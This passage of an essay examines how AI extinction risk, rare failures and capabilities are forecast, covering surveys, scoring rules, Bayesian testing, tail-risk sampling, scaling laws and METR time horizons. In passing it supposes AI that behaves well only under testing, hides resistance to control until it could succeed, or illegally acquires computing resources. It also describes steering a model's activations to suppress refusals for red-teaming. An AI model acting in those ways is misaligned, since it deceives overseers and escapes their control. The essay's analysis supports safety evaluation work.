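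The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. The institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%. It later gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". titotal notes that the median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views. This is plausible, but the tournament did not test it.

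Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because of who makes them. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement see extinction as a leading concern. This is some reason to adjust the experts' median downwards, though nobody knows by how much.

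In its newer surveys, the institute asks about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, so the results are not directly comparable with the extinction figures. The median expert in 2026 put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For 2100, the experts gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

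A single p(doom) combines a forecast about the technology with a forecast of what people will do about it, a problem that a reader raised in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Asking about separate scenarios partly solves this. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies already work on making it controllable because customers want that. If somebody gives 1% because they expect strict regulation, a minister who takes the figure as a reason not to regulate has misread it.

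### Checking a forecaster's record

If nobody can check the estimates, a government might still trust whoever has forecast best in the past. Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks.

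Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in which the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. F is more accurate, but only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below the floor. Under the logarithmic score, F's average lead per forecast is of the order of ε², or about 0.0001. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that, so detecting the lead would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, the lead is of the order of ε³, and detecting it would take about 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

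This calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so that either might have the luckier set. If they forecast the same events, they give identical answers on 99% of them, and luck on those events affects both scores equally. Only the rare events matter. When one of them happens, which has probability p, F scores lower than G by ln(ε/p). When it does not happen, F scores higher by about ε − p. F's average lead over all forecasts is therefore

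∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (ε − p)] dp = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

and the variance of the lead is approximately

∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

After N forecasts, F's expected total lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × ε/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

Nε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2, and so N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000

The same method gives about 81,000 for the Brier score. These figures are rough because the method assumes the total lead follows a bell curve, when it depends on very few surprises. Of the 108,000 events, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%. F expects about five of those to happen, and G about eleven. A tournament limited to such rare events could therefore distinguish F from G with roughly a thousand questions.

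So exaggeration of rare risks can be detected, but hardly ever with human forecasters, because they answer too few questions. The 2022 tournament had 172, whereas AI forecasters could answer a hundred thousand. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy declines on less ordinary ones.

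Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection to track records is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction by AI. The tournament offers a small test of whether better short-term forecasters favour any particular estimate of extinction risk. By 2025, 38 of its questions had known answers, including several on AI benchmarks, where both groups had underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A government therefore cannot yet use the record to choose between estimates of 3% and 0.38%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly help either, since the first estimate implies a 97% chance of survival and the second a 99.62% chance.

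### What a number can still do

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that numbers are more precise than words. An expert who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely" might mean 5% or one in a million, and a space agency would plan differently for each. He also argues that a probability does not have to show how much the person giving it knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how well founded the number is can ask. Finally, he argues that these probabilities are useful in practice. Events that a good forecasting team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and a trader who uses the team's figure will do better than one who guesses.

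The first two arguments work for any subject, including extinction. The third needs a record of whether similar forecasts came true, and there isn't one for extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars. His claim that somebody with no knowledge at all should start at 50% is harder to defend, because someone equally ignorant about whether AI will destroy, harm or benefit humanity could just as well start at a third for each. The starting point makes little difference, though, since he thinks everyone knows enough relevant facts, such as that most technologies do not destroy the world, to move well away from 50%.

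Contradictions are also easier to notice when probabilities are given as numbers. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates cannot all be right. The probability of both an attack and extinction would be 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total for extinction. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if she had said only that extinction was "negligible", that an attack was "unlikely", and that an attack would make her "more worried".

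Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can in principle be given probabilities. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and he and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments. They have no objection to extinction forecasts as academic work or for private decisions, but they oppose governments relying on them because nobody has so far shown a sound basis for any of the numbers.

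### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

A very low estimate can be unreliable even when it comes from careful science. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability a reader needs is

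P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received the scrutiny that the top journals get.

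Physicists have faced this problem with particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an analysis put the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however high the risk. The corrected argument still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. For the later Large Hadron Collider, a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks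 in Scientific Research* (2017), but the chance that he had made a mistake was vastly greater.

Allowing for a flaw in an argument can also lower an estimate, if the argument implies near-certain catastrophe. The formula therefore pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, and it barely changes moderate ones when the argument is as solid as collider physics. Arguments about AI are much less solid. A forecaster whose reasoning implies a one in a million chance of extinction might allow a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. That forecaster should say about 0.1%. Another forecaster, whose reasoning implies a 90% chance of extinction, might allow a 50% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the same 1% chance of extinction if it is. That forecaster should say 45.5%.

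This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking the estimates are inflated. They observe that scoring rules heavily penalize a forecaster for giving too low a probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the top of their range. But if a forecaster gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million, the correct probability is the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the top of the range because the lower figure adds almost nothing.

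The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider we have very little idea what value to use. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the risk when the model itself is wrong, so any forecaster who makes the correction ends up with a guess. The formula is still useful because it makes figures like one in a million very hard to defend for AI, but forecasters can't use it to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

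### Choosing without a number

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people have to work with rough expert judgements whenever doing nothing is one of the options. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. The engineers were right, even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. But the comparison makes AI forecasts seem better grounded than they are, because those engineers worked for the company that supplied the seals and had data on how cold affected them.

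A decision can also imply a number that nobody has stated. Suppose a rule would cost $500 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government values avoiding extinction at $1,000 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth having if

0.1 × p × $1,000 trillion > $500 billion, and so p > 0.5%

A government that rejects the rule because p is unknown acts as if p were below 0.5%. The tournament's superforecasters, with a median estimate of 0.38%, would advise against the rule, and its AI experts, at 3%, would support it.

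Narayanan and Kapoor reply first that a government needs more than a favourable calculation. It has to justify a restriction to the people it burdens, such as companies that rely on openly available models, and it should not limit their freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their second reply is that the calculation assumes the rule would reduce the risk, whereas they think restricting AI development would probably increase it. But this is also a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event, so by their own standard it needs evidence. A reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of it if the forecasts are so unreliable.

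Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Price about the burden of proof. They place it on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Price places it on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. A difficulty with his principle is that almost any probability would justify the rule if the government valued survival highly enough. If the government in the example valued survival a hundred times more highly, the threshold would fall to 0.005%, and both groups of forecasters would support the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Price replies that the problem does not arise here, because the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are "very far from tiny", but his reply depends on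 the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

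## When evidence can narrow uncertainty and when it cannot

Disputes over the burden of proof matter less when somebody can run a test that settles the question. How far a test result should change a belief is easiest to see when Bayes' theorem is in the form of odds. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much work went into the test.

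### Weak tests and strong tests

Suppose engineers want to know whether a new AI model is reliable enough to manage a hospital's records without supervision. They start by assuming a 10% chance that it is, or odds of 1 to 9. They then give it ten easy tasks. A reliable model passes each task with probability 0.99, and an unreliable one with probability 0.97. If the model passes all ten, the odds rise by a factor of (0.99/0.97)¹⁰, or about 1.23, and the chance that the model is reliable goes from 10% to 12%.

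Suppose the engineers use five hard tasks instead, which a reliable model passes with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.3. Each pass triples the odds that the model is reliable, so five passes multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. The odds become 27 to 1, a 96% chance that the model is reliable. To reach the same odds with easy tasks, they would need about 270 passes in a row.

A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. If a reliable model fails an easy task with probability 0.01 and an unreliable one with probability 0.03, one failure divides the odds that a model is reliable by three, which cancels the evidence from about 54 passes.

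Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for a model of either kind, passing one task does not make passing the next more likely. If the five hard tasks are really one task in slightly different words, five passes may provide little more evidence than one pass, which would raise the chance only to 25%.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds another early version in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

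*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If you don't know which urn the marble came from, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. If you can find out before deciding, you will take the bet only if it came from urn X, which raises the average to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

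The proof generalises this. If A stands for the available acts and E for the possible results of the observation, then

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

where the sums run over the results and each maximum is over the acts. The left side is the value of choosing the best act for each result, and the right side is the value of choosing one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. It will do at least as well as a government that has to use a single regime everywhere, because it could always choose the same one for every state.

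The two sides are equal when no result would change the decision. If the engineers will use the model only when its chance of being reliable is above 50%, the ten easy tasks are worth nothing to them, even if free, because the best possible result would put that chance at only 12%. The five hard tasks could change their decision.

The theorem holds on average, so a particular piece of evidence can still mislead. It also assumes that people have a precise probability for every possibility, update by Bayes' theorem, choose the act with the highest expected utility, and know that they will go on doing so. "Free" means that getting the evidence uses up no money, time or opportunity and does not change how good the outcomes are. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to tell you how a novel ends. Listening would be free in the ordinary sense, but it would spoil the book. The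 theorem also requires that making the observation does not affect the events on which the decision depends.

Tests of advanced AI often fail to meet these last conditions. Testing takes time while competitors keep working, and somebody has to build the system first. The test can also cause the harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

Ahmed and Salow add that people must be able to tell exactly what they have observed. Suppose a clock has sixty unmarked positions and one hand, which you can read only to within one position. A bet on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, and so does a bet on "odd". If the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on "even" and lose. The same thing happens at every position, so you would do better not to look and to buy neither bet. This result depends on treating the three positions as equally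 likely. Someone who put 80% on the middle one would buy the winning bet.

### Evidential screening

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from early 2026, argues that strong evidence about an AI catastrophe may be impossible to obtain in advance. Astronomers who start with different beliefs about an asteroid's path soon agree, because each new observation fits some paths better than others. The essay contrasts this with two views of AI. One camp expects advanced AI to pursue aims its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results, while the other expects institutions to keep it safe. Both would expect AI's history so far to look much as it does, so another year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and each camp keeps the odds it started with. This is evidential screening, in which rival hypotheses fit the available evidence equally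 well. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would not bring the two camps into agreement.

Years without a catastrophe are evidence against some pessimistic views of AI, but not all of them. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe every year gives ten safe years a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while someone who expects no catastrophe gives them 100%. Ten safe years therefore cut the odds of the first view relative to the second by almost two thirds. The odds stay the same only if the pessimist expects AI to be harmless until it reaches a level of capability that no system has reached yet. Some people who fear AI do expect this, because a system that resists human control might not show it until it could succeed.

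One reader objected in the comments that physics can predict the effects of an unprecedented meteor impact, and that strong evidence about AI is common too, because both sides of the debate rely on claims about algorithms and economics that others can check. The essay's writer replied that everyone agrees on how meteors work, whereas the AI camps disagree about the mechanism, and no amount of data can separate two theories that fit it equally well. That last point is true, but the reader and the writer disagreed about whether the AI theories do fit the data equally well. A camp can always add an assumption to its theory after a surprise, but in the essay's own mathematics, each added assumption makes the theory longer to state and so lowers its starting probability.

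The Forecasting Research Institute's exercise with concerned and sceptical forecasters gives the premise some support. Even the answer to one of the best questions they found would hardly narrow their disagreement by 2030. The likelihood ratios differed from 1, but by too little to settle the argument by then.

The camps may also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. One example in the essay is an AI model that finds many unknown software flaws. One camp sees capability advancing faster than control, and the other sees a warning that will make governments act in time. Suppose the first camp starts at 50% for a catastrophe and thinks the finding is twice as likely if one is coming. The second starts at 10% and thinks the finding is half as likely if one is coming. Under Bayes' theorem, the first camp should move up to 67% and the second down to 5%.

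Agreement is slow when many results are like this. Suppose the camps start ten steps apart, and each result either narrows or widens the gap by one step. Closing the gap takes 50 results on average if 60% of results narrow it, and 500 if 51% do.

The essay proposes that the camps agree beforehand on an observable event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. One example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Such an agreement would stop people from deciding what a result means after they have seen it. But the institute's exercise suggests that good questions about such events are hard to find, and an event alarming enough to convince both camps might leave little time to respond.

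The camps also need to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. If it means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history could confirm that one had happened, because people might still recover later. A definition based on the number of deaths avoids this problem.

### Failures too rare to observe

Even when everybody agrees on what a failure is and what it would mean, it may be too rare to appear in a test. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

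p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a run like that would happen less than 5% of the time. To show that a rate is below one in a million, testers therefore need about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and the testers have to notice any failure.

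*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied this kind of reasoning to software on which lives depend. Both concluded that testing before use could not demonstrate the very low failure rates people wanted for such systems. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the bound requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

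Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a company can run millions of queries at once. Grading the answers may be harder than running the queries. An expert who spent a minute on each of three million answers would need nearly thirty years of full-time work. A bound of one failure in a million may also be too weak for a popular product, because at two billion queries a day it would still allow 2,000 failures a day.

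A model can seem safe only because testers asked each question once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead sampled each word at random according to its probability, and collected 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

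Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rates with fewer samples. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which makes it refuse less often, and collect answers from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe version gives 10% of the time and the original gives once in 100,000 counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, and each estimate applies only to one exact wording. Innocuous changes in wording sometimes shifted the rate by several orders of magnitude.

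### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test set at all. For each test query, they measure the probability p that it triggers a particular behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. They convert this into a score, −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten highest. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that the highest score should rise by about the same amount whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit a straight line and extend it, as in this invented example:

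| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Chance that it triggers the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.3 | 2.5% |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their forecasts of the worst query, across test sets of several sizes, were less accurate. About 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

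The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach after a failure would break this assumption. The method also assumes the line stays straight, which the researchers checked only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. They expect it to work for billions of queries, but going from a thousand queries to a billion extends the line a millionfold. As with the curve for deaths from terrorism, a slight bend beyond the data could change the answer greatly.

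A newer method estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts by a fixed mathematical rule, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, search near them for prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But a different rule for generating prompts gave very different probabilities for the same model. They therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models under the same rule, and warn against treating them as rates in real use.

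### Dilation

Evidence can even make a belief less precise. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and hides it. She also knows whether some event X has happened. You know nothing about X, so you represent your belief by every probability x from 0 to 1. She tells you only that the coin "matches", meaning either that it landed heads and X happened, or that it landed tails and X did not. Since the coin and the event are independent,

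P(match) = ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

P(heads | match) = ½x / ½ = x

Your probability of heads was exactly ½, and it now ranges from 0 to 1. If she had told you that the coin did not match, your probability of heads would be 1 − x, which covers the same range. Philosophers call this widening dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993.

Either answer leaves you knowing less about the coin, which seems odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that your friend's answer is irrelevant to the coin only if x is ½. Anyone who thought X likely would take a match as evidence of heads, and anyone who thought X unlikely would take it as evidence of tails. People with different values of x would agree that the probability of heads is ½ before the answer and disagree after it, without any of them making a mistake.

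The same arithmetic applies to a grading program of unknown accuracy. Suppose a model's answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the grader judges right and wrong answers correctly with the same probability x. If the grader marks the answer as right, the chance that it is right becomes x. With no information about the grader's accuracy, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the accuracy is known to be between 60% and 90%, the chance is also between 60% and 90%, which is less precise than the original 50% but much more useful. Testers can therefore narrow the range by first trying the grader on answers that people have already marked.

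Good's theorem also fails when there is dilation. Bradley and Steele change their example so that the two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles split between them in an unknown way. Before you know which urn was chosen, the probability of black is exactly ½, and the bet is worth 1. Once you know the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. A person who judges options by their worst case would then refuse the bet and get 0, so they would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was chosen. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every probability in the range. This rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows them to.

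Ordinary evidence cannot reduce complete ignorance, represented by a range from 0 to 1, because probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 stay the same whatever the likelihood ratio. Hardly anyone is that ignorant about AI. If someone's range for the hospital model runs from 1% to 99%, five passes on the hard tasks change it to a range from 71% to almost 100%, while ten passes on the easy tasks leave it almost the same. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, note that Bayesians often defend their starting probabilities by showing that they "wash out" in the long run, although the short run is often more important. With weak tests, people may have to decide before that happens.

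### Possibilities missing from the test

All these methods start from a list of possibilities. Good's theorem requires a complete list of the states of the world, and Jones and colleagues need to know which behaviour to measure. Suppose the engineers who gave the model five hard tasks had forgotten that it might be reliable only in tests. If they had given this possibility a probability of 1%, their calculation would have been as follows:

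| The model is | Before | Chance of passing each task | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10% | 0.9 | 86% |
| Unreliable | 89% | 0.3 | 3% |
| Reliable only in tests | 1% | 0.95 | 11% |

If the testers left out the possibility in the last row, they would report a 96% chance that the model is reliable and would see no sign of a mistake in the results. More tasks of the same kind would not help, because each further pass would slightly favour the omitted possibility over reliability.

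The 3/n bound has the same limit. Three million answers without an invented legal citation put a bound on the rate of invented citations, but not on the rate of a harm that nobody checked for. Testers can sometimes discover such a harm by accident if they let a system act in ways they did not plan for. OpenAI's cybersecurity test showed that agents could attack an outside company, although it was not designed to find that out. A multiple-choice test could not have shown this. A company that keeps full records can also search the three million old answers for a harm that somebody thinks of later, and may get a bound on its rate without running new trials.

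## What has been forecast before it was built, and how well

Engineers can forecast how a system will perform before they build it by testing smaller ones and extending the pattern. Their most accurate forecasts are of a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss. Researchers measure loss on text the model never saw in training, and some call it log-perplexity.

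### Scaling laws

As developers increase a model's size, data and computing power, its loss falls along a regular curve called a power law, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. For computing power C, a common form of the scaling law is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, A and α by fitting the curve to the losses of models they have already trained.

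In an invented example, a company trains three small models, each with a hundred times the computing power of the one before, and their losses are 3.1, 2.3 and 1.9. The first step lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. Under the formula, each further hundredfold increase halves the drop, which makes α about 0.15. The next model should therefore reach 1.7, and the floor E is 1.5. Had the company measured the second loss as 2.32 instead of 2.30, it would forecast 1.67 for the next model and put the floor at 1.41. A small measurement error therefore shifts the estimated floor much more than the forecast for the next model.

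OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve relating loss to computing power, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. The report describes the prediction as very accurate.

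OpenAI had trained the small models by the same methods as GPT-4. A scaling law predicts how much a given method will improve with more computing power, but methods change. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A company can forecast its next model well because it knows which methods it will use, while an outsider forecasting the models of 2029 also has to guess the methods.

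### From loss to abilities

Few people care about loss for its own sake. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists what the company's models could do at different losses. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. These differences in loss look small. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rises from 37% to 47%.

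Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these losses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes the same point more sharply: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI staff had already described the problem when discussing an earlier model. *GPT 4.5* records one of them saying that the loss is predictable, but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "mysterious ways".

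The dispute over whether anyone could forecast better goes back to 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In one example, GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores stayed close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then jumped.

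Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

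Scores that give partial credit can improve steadily from model to model while scores that give none stay near zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the models improved smoothly.

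This shows that researchers could have forecast some of the jumps by tracking a smoother score. The jumps still matter to users, since a bank needs the whole sum to be right. Researchers also have to know which smoother score to track. For addition they can count correct digits, but nobody has a comparable score for progress towards proving a famous conjecture.

Developers have had some success forecasting performance on tasks that small models can partly do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But its report also describes a task, judging whether a bet was wise, where GPT-4 reversed the trend of earlier models getting worse as they grew.

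In 2024, Meta forecast its Llama 3 model's score on a test of school science questions in two steps. It used computing power to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted this probability into a score. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude of computing power and was only slightly too low. But for the second step, Meta also used data from older, larger models that could already answer many of the questions. A developer forecasting an ability that no model has yet would lack this data.

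Success of this kind is also less common than individual examples suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the pattern completely.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would miss changes in capability after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward good outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but on an index of general capability, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives GPT-4o a score of 127 and o3 a score of 149. For models with public weights, Ivanov,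 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that capability at a constant loss rises 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, about half of recent progress would not show up in loss.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks are a poor basis for long forecasts because models soon master each one, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example that someone in 2013 could have estimated 2015's speech recognition scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

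METR's time horizon puts tasks that range from seconds to many hours on a single scale, the time a human expert needs. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time an expert takes, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through these two points has a β of about 0.8 and gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, so the horizon does not measure how long a model can work on its own.

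METR has since revised its task set, which changes the estimates somewhat. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

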